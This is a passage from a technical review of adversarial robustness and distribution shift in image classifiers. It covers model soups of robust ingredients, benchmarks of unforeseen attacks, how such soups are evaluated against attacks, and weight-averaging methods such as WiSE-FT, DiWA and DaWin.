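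Adaptation also gets harder as the list of attacks grows. With mixing weights in steps of 0.2, three ingredients give 21 possible soups, four give 56 and six give 252. The defender has to test each soup against every known attack. If six ingredients are mixed equally, the soup includes only a sixth of the change that fine-tuning made to each one. Some attacks may not need their own ingredient, as with $l_2$ on CIFAR-10, but the defender has to find out which ones.

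The experiments provide little evidence of robustness to unforeseen attacks. All the attacks were in $l_\infty$, $l_2$ or $l_1$, and each norm had its own ingredient. The nearest thing to a test is the best CIFAR-10 soup, which contained no $l_2$ ingredient. But Croce's team compared the soups by union accuracy, which included $l_2$ attacks, and the convex hull argument already predicts some $l_2$ robustness at those budgets. The soup's result therefore provides almost no evidence about attacks outside the $l_p$ family.

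### How other defences cope with unforeseen attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They adversarially trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100 and averaged each network's scores over six attacks: $l_1$, elastic warping, JPEG, fog, snow and a patterned noise called Gabor. Each score compared the network's accuracy, summed over six distortion sizes, with the best accuracy achievable by training on that attack. Testing at only one size can mislead, since one $l_2$-trained network looked robust to small warps but failed on large ones.

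Training against a stronger version of a known attack can make a network less robust to other attacks. When Kang's group raised the $l_\infty$ training budget from 4 to 16 brightness steps, the $l_\infty$ score rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average over the six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Training against $l_2$ attacks gave a better average, at best 50.7. The ingredient that is most robust in a known norm may therefore be a poor choice for a soup meant to resist unforeseen attacks.

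A 2023 revision by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues has eight main attacks. Each uses projected gradient descent to adjust the settings of a visible effect, such as the intensity of individual snowflakes, rather than the pixels directly. Wood overlays concentric rings, Glitch shifts the colours in horizontal bands, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, and Pixel makes parts of the image blocky. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet.

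| Attack | ResNet-50, nominal | ResNet-50, $l_\infty$ | ResNet-50, $l_2$ | ViT-B16, $l_\infty$ | ConvNeXt-V2-large, nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 52.6 | 0.0 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 26.3 | 39.1 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 34.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 21.4 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 16.1 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 15.5 |
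| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 27.1 | 4.0 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 19.5 | 23.1 |
| Mean | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 25.8 | 19.2 |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $l_2$ training as the stronger baseline, but its lead over $l_\infty$ here comes entirely from JPEG. Over the other seven attacks, the two ResNet-50s average 10.2% and 10.4%.

The ViT-B16 column is the most relevant to soups because this network has the same architecture and $l_\infty$ budget as $\theta_\infty$, the starting network of the ImageNet soups. Their clean accuracy is also nearly the same (76.8% compared with 76.9%), so $\theta_\infty$ would probably score similarly. The ViT-B16 network has some resistance to every attack, but its union accuracy can't exceed 8.1%, its accuracy against Kaleidoscope.

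ConvNeXt-V2-large, a convolutional network with no $l_\infty$ robustness, does better than the ViT-B16 on five of the eight attacks. A soup of nominal and robust ingredients might combine the strengths of both. But ConvNeXt-V2-large is a bigger network with far more pre-training data, and the nominal ResNet-50 has almost no robustness to the attacks, so we can't assume that a nominal copy of ViT-B16 would help as much.

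Several training methods do better than a single norm:

- Perceptual adversarial training, by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, limits how different an attacked image looks, estimated from the hidden layers of a classifier. On 100 ImageNet classes, it raised the mean accuracy over the eight attacks from 22.6% for the best $l_p$ training to 26.2%. A penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised it further, to 29.5%.
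- PixMix, a form of data augmentation, raised the mean on CIFAR-10 from 41.4% to 47.4% when Kaufmann's team combined it with $l_\infty$ training at 8/255.
- Madaan, Shin and Hwang's training on all three norms reached 51.1% on CIFAR-10. The text of the study gives 21.4% for the best single-norm network, but its own tables show 41% to 46%, so the gain is probably five to ten points instead of thirty.

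The last result is the most encouraging for soups, because it suggests that robustness to several $l_p$ norms helps a little against attacks outside the $l_p$ family. But that network was trained on the norms jointly, and a soup might not have the same benefit.

All these scores are averages, and worst-case scores are much lower. For *MultiRobustBench*, Dai and colleagues tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. They divided each network's accuracy under each attack by that of an 18-layer network trained on that attack. The best average score was 67.76 out of 100, again from multi-norm training by Madaan's method, with extra data. The best worst-case score was 3.30, from perceptual training with a similar penalty. Even this network was at most 3.3% accurate against some attack, while random guessing would give 10%. The leaderboard lists no soups among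 its defence types.

Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest. No network scored above 38.48 against elastic attacks, averaged over their strengths. Longer perceptual training raised the average score over all attacks but lowered the worst-case score because of the elastic attacks.

Networks resist a new attack better when it resembles one they were trained on. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues attacked 20 CIFAR-10 defences in the $l_0$ norm, which counts how many values the attacker changes. They scored each network over the whole range of budgets, as a percentage of what picking the best of the 20 for each image would achieve. A network that Maini and colleagues had trained on $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ scored 64.6, and one trained on $l_1$ alone scored 63.4. Both beat one of the two networks trained specifically for $l_0$, which scored 56.8.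 No network trained only on $l_\infty$ exceeded 41.2. A soup with an $l_1$ ingredient may well have some $l_0$ robustness, though none of the 30 networks in the study is a soup.

### Adapting once the attack is known

A deployed classifier needs both unforeseen robustness and adaptation, at different times. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that includes both. Let $K(t)$ be the attacks known at time $t$. The loss under the strongest known attack for each image must stay below $\delta_{\text{known}}$, except during a grace period $\Delta t$ after someone discovers a new attack, when a higher limit $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ applies. The defense depends only on the network's unforeseen robustness during the grace period, and the defender must have adapted the network by the end of it.

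Their method trains a network for 100 epochs on the attacks known at the start and fine-tunes it for ten epochs whenever a new one appears. Fine-tuning only on the new attack makes the network lose some robustness to the old ones. Continuing to use the old attacks in training helps, either with MAX or by sampling one attack per batch as in E-AT. Dai's team also add a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's class scores:

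$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \big\|f(\theta, x+\delta) - f(\theta, x)\big\|_2,$$

where the sum runs over the $N$ training images and $\Delta(x)$ contains the changes that the attack may make to $x$. The penalty raised union accuracy by 5.48 points over $l_2$ attacks, small spatial warps and colour changes. In fine-tuning alone, it gained up to 7.85 points.

They justify the penalty with a theorem. If $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ are the losses under two attacks and $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the larger, then apart from a term for sampling error,

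$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \le M\,(r_1 + r_2),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the average largest movements of the scores under each attack, and $M$ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores. The bound is correct, but it explains less than it seems to. An attacker who may also leave the image alone can never do worse than the clean loss, so $\mathcal{L}_2$ is at least the clean loss, and $Mr_1$ alone is enough for the bound. Suppose attack 1 is new and attack 2 is the one in training. The penalty then reduces $r_2$, which the bound doesn't need, and guarantees nothing about $r_1$. The case for the penalty against unforeseen attacks therefore rests on the experiments.

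A soup offers another remedy for the lost robustness, since the network from before the fine-tuning still has it. If $\theta_2$ is the $l_2$ network and $\theta_{2\to\text{warp}}$ is its copy fine-tuned only for warps, the defender could test

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_2 + \alpha\,\theta_{2\to\text{warp}}$$

for several values of $\alpha$ without any further training. The baselines that Dai and colleagues list don't include this. Their CIFAR-10 networks are WideResNet-28-10s with ten epochs of fine-tuning, the same architecture and length as in the CIFAR-10 soups, so the experiment would be easy to add. It would directly test whether soups can adapt to an attack outside the $l_p$ family.

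### How to attack a soup

Once the mixing weights are fixed, a soup is an ordinary network. If its ingredients are deterministic and differentiable, so is the soup, and standard white-box attacks (in which the attacker knows all the weights) apply without modification. Unlike a mixture of experts, it has no router to attack, and it has no random step to average over. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) invite outsiders to supplement AutoAttack with attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness. Soups should also be tested with such attacks.

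The evaluation has to assume that the attacker knows the mixing weights. Keeping them secret would add little protection, because an attacker who has the ingredients could try all 21 mixtures on the coarse grid, and an image that fools one soup will probably fool soups with similar weights. The attack must also target the soup itself, not only its ingredients.

An attacker can exploit a defender's changes to the mixture. If the defender responds to a wave of $l_1$ attacks by moving most of the weight to the $l_1$ copy, the attacker can return to $l_\infty$ attacks, against which the new mixture is weaker. Each mixture in use therefore needs testing against all the known attacks, including those that seem to have stopped. If the system picks the mixture automatically based on incoming images, the attacker can try to influence that choice, so the tests have to cover the whole system.

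Choosing a mixture by its robust accuracy requires labelled validation images and a fresh attack on every candidate soup. Reusing images attacked against one network, such as $\theta_\infty$, would make the other soups look more robust than they are, because the attack was not optimised against them. The final test also needs images that were not used to choose the mixture.

A claim of unforeseen robustness also needs tests on attacks that were not used to choose the mixture. Testing 21 soups on the eight main attacks of Kaufmann and colleagues and reporting the best one measures adaptation, because those attacks were used to choose the mixture. The benchmark has eleven further attacks, which Kaufmann's team set aside for tuning defences and for fuller tests. One could choose the mixture on those eleven, freeze it, and then test it on the main eight. A smaller experiment would choose the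 mixture using two $l_p$ norms and test it on the third.

### Rankings depend on the budget

A mixture that is best at one perturbation budget may not be best at another. In the earlier linear example, the classifier $u$ withstood the $l_\infty$ attack and $v$ withstood the $l_1$ attack. With budgets of 0.7 for $l_\infty$ and 1.2 for $l_1$, the mixture with the largest worst-case margin has about 44% of its weight on $v$. If the $l_1$ budget rises to 1.4, that mixture fails against the $l_1$ attack, while a mixture with 56% on $v$ still withstands both attacks.

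Scionis and colleagues show that the ranking of real defences changes with the attack budget. They used minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the network on each image. If $d(x)$ is the size of that change, robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images with $d(x) > \varepsilon$, so one set of attacks gives robust accuracy at every budget. They also ranked the same networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under $l_2$, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under $l_\infty$.

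Some of these changes in ranking are less worrying than they seem. At a budget near zero, networks are essentially ranked by clean accuracy, which often conflicts with robustness. Under $l_\infty$, Scionis's team found just one pair of networks whose order changed only above the standard budget.

Maini's jointly trained network is a clearer example of how a comparison at one budget can mislead. At the standard $l_2$ budget of 0.5, it has 58.9% robust accuracy, while a network that Wang and colleagues trained for $l_\infty$ has 70.3%. At larger budgets the order reverses, and over the whole range Maini's network is slightly ahead, with a score of 60.4 against 59.5. A comparison at 0.5 alone would therefore make joint training look much worse in $l_2$ than it is. Testing a soup at only one budget could likewise make it look better or worse than it is.

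Whole curves take a lot of computation. The fastest set of attacks that Scionis's team recommend makes 4,000 passes through the network per image in each norm, about 50 times as many as the 40-step attack used in most of the soup experiments. The strongest set makes 12,000. But a stronger attack can only lower a curve, so if a new soup's curve under the fast attacks lies below an old soup's curve under the strong ones, the defender can reject the new soup without running the strong attacks on it. This would quickly eliminate bad mixtures, though neighbouring soups will often be too close for the fast attacks to separate.

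## Choosing the soup for a new image distribution

Choosing a soup for a natural shift takes less computation than choosing one for an attack, because testing a soup requires only one forward pass per labelled image, with no attack to run. Croce and colleagues searched for the best soup on each of eight test sets and reached a mean accuracy of 64.24%, about four points above the best conventional network in their comparison. But they chose each soup using labelled images from the test set itself, and one small test set accounts for most of the difference.

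### The grid search

The ingredients are four ViT-B16 networks: $\theta_\infty$, its copies fine-tuned for $l_2$ and $l_1$, and a nominal copy that had 100 epochs of fine-tuning to make it slightly more accurate on clean images. The candidates are the soups

$$w_1\,\theta_\infty + w_2\,\theta_{\infty\to2} + w_3\,\theta_{\infty\to1} + w_4\,\theta_{\infty\to\text{nominal}}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

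where each weight can take any value from −0.4 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2. One candidate, for example, takes 1.4 times $\theta_\infty$ and subtracts 0.4 times the nominal copy. Croce and colleagues report 460 such soups, although a direct count gives 480. Only 56 of them have all their weights between zero and one, so about seven in eight extrapolate.

For each test set, they drew 1,000 random images, picked the soup with the highest accuracy on them, and then measured its accuracy on the whole set. Conflict Stimuli has only 1,280 images, so they used all of them for both steps. For ImageNet-C, they combined the results over every corruption type and severity. They also picked a single soup for general use, based on the highest mean accuracy over the eight samples.

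Testing 460 soups on 1,000 images takes 460,000 forward passes. This is roughly an eighth of the computation in one epoch of ordinary ImageNet training, which runs a forward and a backward pass on each of 1.28 million images.

### Results on ImageNet and its variants

The soups were compared with several other models of the same architecture. AdvProp trains on clean and attacked images together. Pyramid-AT does adversarial training with an attack designed for vision transformers. The masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in hidden parts of images and then trains on ImageNet labels. Rebuffi and colleagues tested their own soup, which averages two classification tokens, on the same eight sets. The last column of the table leaves out Conflict Stimuli.

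| Network | Passes per image | Mean of eight sets | Mean of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training with MAX | 1 | 51.36% | 50.15% |
| Joint training with SAT | 1 | 52.75% | 51.84% |
| Nominal training | 1 | 55.84% | 59.46% |
| Adversarial training ($\theta_\infty$) | 1 | 56.09% | 55.61% |
| MAE | 1 | 57.23% | 61.44% |
| Pyramid-AT | 1 | 58.86% | 61.94% |
| AdvProp | 1 | 60.14% | 63.16% |
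| Ensemble, nominal and adversarial | 2 | 58.99% | 60.79% |
| Ensemble of the four ingredients | 4 | 60.02% | 60.59% |
| One soup for all sets | 1 | 59.46% | 62.45% |
| A soup for each set | 1 | 64.24% | 63.84% |
| Token soup, $\beta = 0.9$ | 1 | 61.23% | 64.27% |
| Token ensemble | 2 | 62.18% | 64.05% |

Joint training on $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ is the soups' strongest competitor under attack, but it comes last here. This is mainly because its clean accuracy is low (72.08% for MAX and 73.76% for SAT), which carries over to most of the variants.

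The single soup for all sets does worse than AdvProp and slightly worse than an ensemble of its own ingredients, though the ensemble takes four times the computation per image. Croce and colleagues also chose the soup's weights using labelled images from all eight sets, an advantage AdvProp did not have. Averaging robust and nominal weights therefore did not produce a better general-purpose classifier than the best existing method, so the case for the soups depends on choosing a different one for each distribution.

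### Where the four-point lead comes from

The per-set soups beat every competitor from the same study on four of the eight sets. The table compares them with the token soup and the three conventional networks that score best on at least one set.

| Set | AdvProp | MAE | $\theta_\infty$ | A soup for each set | Token soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.39% | 83.10% | 76.88% | 82.29% | 83.69% |
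| ImageNet-ReaL | 88.06% | 88.02% | 83.91% | 87.89% | 88.50% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 73.17% | 72.80% | 64.81% | 71.95% | 73.48% |
| ImageNet-A | 34.81% | 37.92% | 12.35% | 38.27% | 38.23% |
| ImageNet-R | 53.04% | 49.30% | 55.76% | 56.39% | 54.74% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.25% | 35.69% | 40.11% | 40.73% | 41.17% |
| Conflict Stimuli | 38.98% | 27.81% | 59.45% | 67.03% | 40.00% |
| ImageNet-C | 70.39% | 63.23% | 55.44% | 69.34% | 70.07% |

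On Conflict Stimuli, the soup is 28 points ahead of AdvProp. Averaged over the eight datasets, this difference contributes 3.5 of the 4.1 points in the overall lead. Without Conflict Stimuli, the soups average 63.84% and AdvProp 63.16%, a lead of about 0.7 points.

The soups are almost 8% better than the closest baseline only on Conflict Stimuli, though Croce and colleagues describe this lead as also holding on other stronger shifts like ImageNet-R. The lead is 0.63 points on ImageNet-R, 0.35 on ImageNet-A and 0.62 on Sketch. These three sets contain enough wrong labels to make gaps this small hard to interpret.

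The mean over all seven sets slightly understates the soups' performance relative to AdvProp on new distributions, because it includes ImageNet, which is not a shift, and ImageNet-ReaL, which has no new images. On the other five sets (V2, A, R, Sketch and C), the soups average 55.3% and AdvProp 54.1%, a lead of 1.2 points.

A fairer comparison would let the competitors use the labels too. Suppose someone uses the labelled images to pick the best of AdvProp, MAE and $\theta_\infty$ for each set. The mean over eight sets is then 63.53%, only 0.7 points below the soups. Without Conflict Stimuli, it is 64.11%, slightly above the soups. This calculation uses whole test sets to pick the best network, which slightly favours the conventional networks. But where the choice is close, the scores are nearly equal, so a wrong pick would lower the mean very little. Most of the benefit of the search therefore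 seems to come from knowing which kind of network suits the new images.

With Conflict Stimuli left out, the token soup averages 64.27% using one setting for every set, more than the soups that Croce and colleagues chose for each set individually. Rebuffi and colleagues also needed labels, because they chose that setting by its mean accuracy on the same eight sets, but they adjusted only one number, once. The choice of attack in training made little difference. When they gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss, the best soup averaged 60.56% with ordinary $l_\infty$ attacks, 59.89% with $l_2$ and 60.49% with the Pyramid attack.

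### The gain on Conflict Stimuli

Choosing and scoring a soup on the same 1,280 images inflates its score, but probably not by enough to explain its 7.6-point lead over $\theta_\infty$. At 67% accuracy, the standard error on 1,280 images is about 1.3 points. If all 460 soups had the same true accuracy and independent errors, the best score would exceed that accuracy by about three standard errors, or four points. Soups with similar weights get mostly the same images right, so the actual excess should be much smaller.

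The second and third best soups scored 66.95% and 66.88%, which also suggests a broad region of good soups rather than one lucky point. The nominal copy had a weight of −0.4, the lowest on the grid, in all the top soups, so a search that included lower weights might find a better soup.

The overlap matters little on the other sets, because the 1,000 images used to choose the soup make up only 13% of ImageNet-A, 10% of ImageNet-V2 and 3% of ImageNet-R.

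### Smaller budgets make worse soups

The robust ingredients were trained against fairly strong attacks, but weaker ones might be better suited to natural shifts. Croce's group therefore repeated the search with ingredients fine-tuned at half and a quarter of the usual budgets (for $l_\infty$, 2/255 and 1/255 instead of 4/255).

| Budgets | One soup for all sets | A soup for each set | ImageNet-R | Conflict Stimuli |
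|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 59.46% | 64.24% | 56.39% | 67.03% |
| Half | 59.10% | 62.83% | 53.80% | 62.19% |
| Quarter | 59.01% | 62.59% | 54.00% | 59.22% |

The last two columns are for the soups chosen for each set. Smaller budgets helped by at most 0.4 points on V2 and ImageNet-C, and clearly hurt performance on ImageNet-R and Conflict Stimuli. The researchers suggest adding several ingredients for the same norm at different budgets, but this would enlarge the grid and make the choice harder.

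### How many labelled images the search needs

A search that needed 1,000 labels for each new kind of image would often be impractical. To find how few were enough, Croce and colleagues set aside 500 of the labelled images for testing and drew 10, 30, 100, 300 or 500 of the others. They picked the soup that did best on the drawn images and measured it on the test images, repeating this 50 times for each sample size. With more than 100 images, accuracy was high and varied little between repetitions, so they conclude that about 100 labelled images are enough.

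The paper's best reply to the objection about labels is that the chosen soups still worked on images that had played no part in the choice, and that choosing them took only 100 labels. That is one label for every ten ImageNet classes, which is far too few to learn the classes afresh but enough for a search that sets just three free parameters.

Still, 100 images can't distinguish between good soups. Suppose two soups differ on 10% of images, in the sense that one is right and the other wrong. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about

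$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{100}} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

with 100 images, and one point with 1,000. A hundred labels will therefore eliminate soups that are much worse than the best, and mistakes among the rest are cheap. But without Conflict Stimuli, the per-set soups are only 1.4 points better than the single soup for all sets. With 100 labels, a user may not reliably gain even that. The small spread at 300 and 500 images is also slightly misleading, since repeated draws of 300 or more from the same few hundred images are largely the same draw.

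### WiSE-FT: averaging a network with its fine-tuned copy

The best-known use of averaged weights under natural shift involves no attacks and only two ingredients. CLIP can classify images without any fine-tuning, or "zero-shot", by comparing the image with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and choosing the class whose caption fits best. Fine-tuning on ImageNet makes it more accurate there but less accurate on shifted images. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed averaging the two networks:

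$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

WiSE-FT averages the weights of a zero-shot network and its fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the scores are linear in the changed weights, so the soup is exactly an ensemble of the two networks. If fine-tuning changes every layer, the soup works because the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one. The table gives WiSE-FT's results for ViT-L/14, a large CLIP network, with all layers fine-tuned.

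| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | $\alpha = 0.5$ | Best $\alpha$ for each row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% | 72.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% | 81.0% |
| Mean of five shifts | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% | 77.4% |

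An equal average beat both ingredients on all six sets. It was also 1.7 to 23.2 points more accurate than the fine-tuned network on six further shifts, including satellite images, wildlife photographs and video frames, and lost at most 0.3 points on the original distribution.

Labels from the shifted sets would have added very little. Setting $\alpha$ separately for each of the five shifts, using every test label, raises the mean from 76.9% to 77.6%. The paper recommends $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the new images and leaves the choice for a particular target to future work. A robust soup has no such safe default because its four ingredients differ more from one another, and the best weights for Conflict Stimuli are far from those for ImageNet.

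Accuracy on the original distribution is a poor guide to accuracy on a shifted one. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at two different learning rates, the networks differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets. Someone who chooses the mix using only ImageNet images could easily miss one that works much better on shifted images.

WiSE-FT's equal average may work so well because each ingredient tends to be more confident where it is more accurate. In a version with only the last layer fine-tuned, the zero-shot network had the larger gap between its two highest scores on shifted images, and the fine-tuned network had the larger gap on ImageNet. Averaging the scores then favours the better network on each kind of image, without anyone having to identify the kind.

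### DiWA: averaging many different training runs

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used no labels from the new distribution. Their method, DiWA, fine-tunes one pre-trained network many times with different learning rates, data augmentation and so on, and averages the runs. It is almost the same recipe as the original model soups, but they developed it separately for distribution shifts and give a theory of when it should help. For squared error and $M$ runs, the expected error of the average is

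$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\right] + O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The bias is the error the runs share. The variance measures how much a single run's prediction varies, and the covariance measures how much two runs' predictions vary together. The last term represents the gap between a soup and an ensemble, and grows with the distance between the weights. If the covariance is half the variance, averaging 20 runs reduces the variance and covariance terms together to 52.5% of a single run's variance, and averaging 60 runs reduces them to 50.8%. Making the runs more different would help more than adding runs, as long as their weights can still be averaged. With extreme training settings, the average sometimes did worse than its members.

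The formula also predicts that DiWA fails when the relation between images and labels changes, because all the runs then make the same mistake and averaging cannot remove it. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this on coloured digits, where colour predicted the label in training and the correlation reversed in the test. Averaging does help when the new images only look different from the training images, because the runs disagree about them and averaging reduces the variance.

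The DiWA experiments used DomainBed, five collections of images in several styles or settings. Each network trains on all styles but one and is tested on the one left out, and the runs to average are chosen using only validation images from the training styles. An average of 20 runs reached 67.6% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for the single run with the best validation accuracy and 67.2% for an ensemble of all 20. An average of 60 runs reached 68.0%, 1.1 points above the previous best method, SWAD, which averages many points of a single run. These gains are small for 60 training runs, but the final network takes no more compute to use than a network from a single run.

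The theory assumes that all the runs come from the same training procedure and so share the same bias. Robust soups break this assumption, which is probably why labels can help them so much. Suppose the soup's output on some image is roughly the weighted average of its ingredients' outputs, and that $\theta_\infty$ is too high by 0.10 and the nominal copy by 0.35. No average with positive weights can be right, but weights of 1.4 and −0.4 give

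$$1.4 \times 0.10 - 0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.$$

A search with labels can find a combination like this, whereas an equal average of runs with the same bias keeps that bias. The search gained most on Conflict Stimuli, which resembles the coloured digits in that texture no longer predicts the label.

DiWA combined runs with different training objectives in one experiment. On one style of the OfficeHome collection, averaging the weights of 20 runs with a single objective gave between 67.3% and 67.8% accuracy, and mixing three objectives gave 68.4%. The difference is about as large as the variation between repetitions.

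### DaWin: a different mix for each image

Oh, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DaWin*, start from the observation that the best mix varies from image to image. They again use zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP, but compute a separate weight for every image from the entropy of each network's predicted probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c,$$

which is zero when the network is certain and high when it is undecided. The weight of the fine-tuned network on image $x$ is

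$$\lambda(x) = \frac{e^{-H_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}}{e^{-H_{\text{zero-shot}}(x)} + e^{-H_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}}.$$

If the zero-shot network has an entropy of 0.5 and the fine-tuned one 1.5, the fine-tuned network gets a weight of 0.27. The weighting needs no labels because it uses entropy in place of the true loss. Entropy and loss were strongly correlated except on images that both networks got wrong.

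Building a new network for every image would be slow, so DaWin sorts the mixing weights into two to five clusters and builds one soup per cluster. The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/32, averaged over the same five shifts as for WiSE-FT. The methods in the last two rows use the true test labels, so they show what a perfectly informed choice of this kind could achieve.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts |
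|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4% | 48.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 78.4% | 47.1% |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha$ chosen on ImageNet | 79.1% | 51.0% |
| Uniform soup of 48 runs | 79.8% | 52.1% |
| Greedy soup of 48 runs | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| DaWin | 78.7% | 54.4% |
| Best mix for each test set, with labels | – | 55.0% |
| Mix for each image, with labels | 83.4% | 60.6% |

DaWin comes within 0.6 points of the best fixed mix for each test set, and finding that mix requires all the test labels. On two larger networks, DaWin still beats WiSE-FT by almost three points, with 66.9% against 64.2% for ViT-B/16 and 76.0% against 73.2% for ViT-L/14. WiSE-FT is at some disadvantage here because its $\alpha$ was tuned for ImageNet, but Oh and colleagues also plot WiSE-FT at nine values of $\alpha$, and DaWin does better than it at every one.

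DaWin needs no labels, but by default it corrects the entropies using all the test images at once, so the images must already be grouped by distribution. A deployed classifier that receives photographs and sketches in random order would have to do without this correction. Each image also passes through both original networks before reaching the soup.

The choice of pre-training data can matter more than any of these methods. Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 69.3% on ImageNet-R, while the robust soup chosen for that set scores 56.39%. On ImageNet-V2 the soup scores higher, at 71.95% against 55.9% for CLIP.

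### Label-free choice with robust ingredients

WiSE-FT, DiWA and DaWin used no adversarially trained ingredients. Croce and colleagues did not try to choose a soup without labels, but they suggest this for future work, along with an automatic search to replace the fixed grid. DaWin's rule extends to more than two networks, so it could be tried on their four ingredients. But it produces only positive weights, so it could not find the combination that did so well on Conflict Stimuli.

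More recent work has mostly used ordinary fine-tuning. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) penalizes complicated functions when fine-tuning CLIP and uses WiSE-FT's average to compare accuracy on ImageNet and the five shifts. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same average to language models to combine the varied answers of early checkpoints with the accuracy of later ones. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) studies shifts in which the classes stay the same but their appearance changes.

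*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) compares ways of adjusting CLIP to unlabelled test images and finds that none is best everywhere. Adapting the normalization layers works much better on corrupted images than on other natural shifts, while methods that accumulate evidence across many images do best on fine-grained classes. So a user without labels may still need to know what kind of shift they face.

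Choosing weights by entropy would be unsafe if some of the images might be attacked. In the earlier example of an attacked image, the nominal network gave a wrong class a probability of 1, and the robust network gave the right class a probability of only 0.6. Their entropies are 0 and 0.67, so DaWin's rule would give the nominal network a weight of 0.66. Their ensemble chooses the wrong class whenever that weight exceeds 1/6.

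## Why robust weights help on some shifts, and whether one soup can do both

Training against attacks often helps with images changed by fog or heavy blur, provided the attack in training is weak or the network keeps a few separate weights for clean images. The reason is not obvious, since fog or heavy blur changes an image far more than an attacker with a small budget could. The benefit is most reliable on sketches, cartoons and images with misleading textures, and the best soups for those images also rely most on robust weights. It is unclear whether these soups still resist attacks, because Croce and colleagues report only the soups' accuracy on unattacked images.

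### Weak attacks protect against corruptions

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several $l_\infty$ budgets. They tested each network on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary training gave 74.5% accuracy. Adversarial training gave 73.8% at the standard budget of 8/255, but 82.7% at 1/255. Large budgets reduce accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Earlier studies had mostly used published robust networks without adjusting the budget, which probably explains why many found no benefit.

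The gain nearly disappears on larger images. On ImageNet-100, with the best budget for each norm, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with $l_\infty$ training and to 48.4% with $l_2$ training.

One possible explanation is that adversarial training makes the loss flatter around each image. For a small $l_2$ budget,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\|_2,$$

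so training against the attack is roughly the same as adding a penalty on the gradient. A network with a small gradient should be less sensitive to any small change, whether or not an attacker chose it. Kireev and colleagues tested this by penalising the gradient directly, and also tried adding random Gaussian noise to the training images:

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% |
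| Gradient penalty | 78.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 80.5% |
| $l_2$ adversarial training | 83.4% |

The gradient penalty gained 3.7 of the 8.8 points that adversarial training gained, so flatness at the original image can't be the whole explanation.

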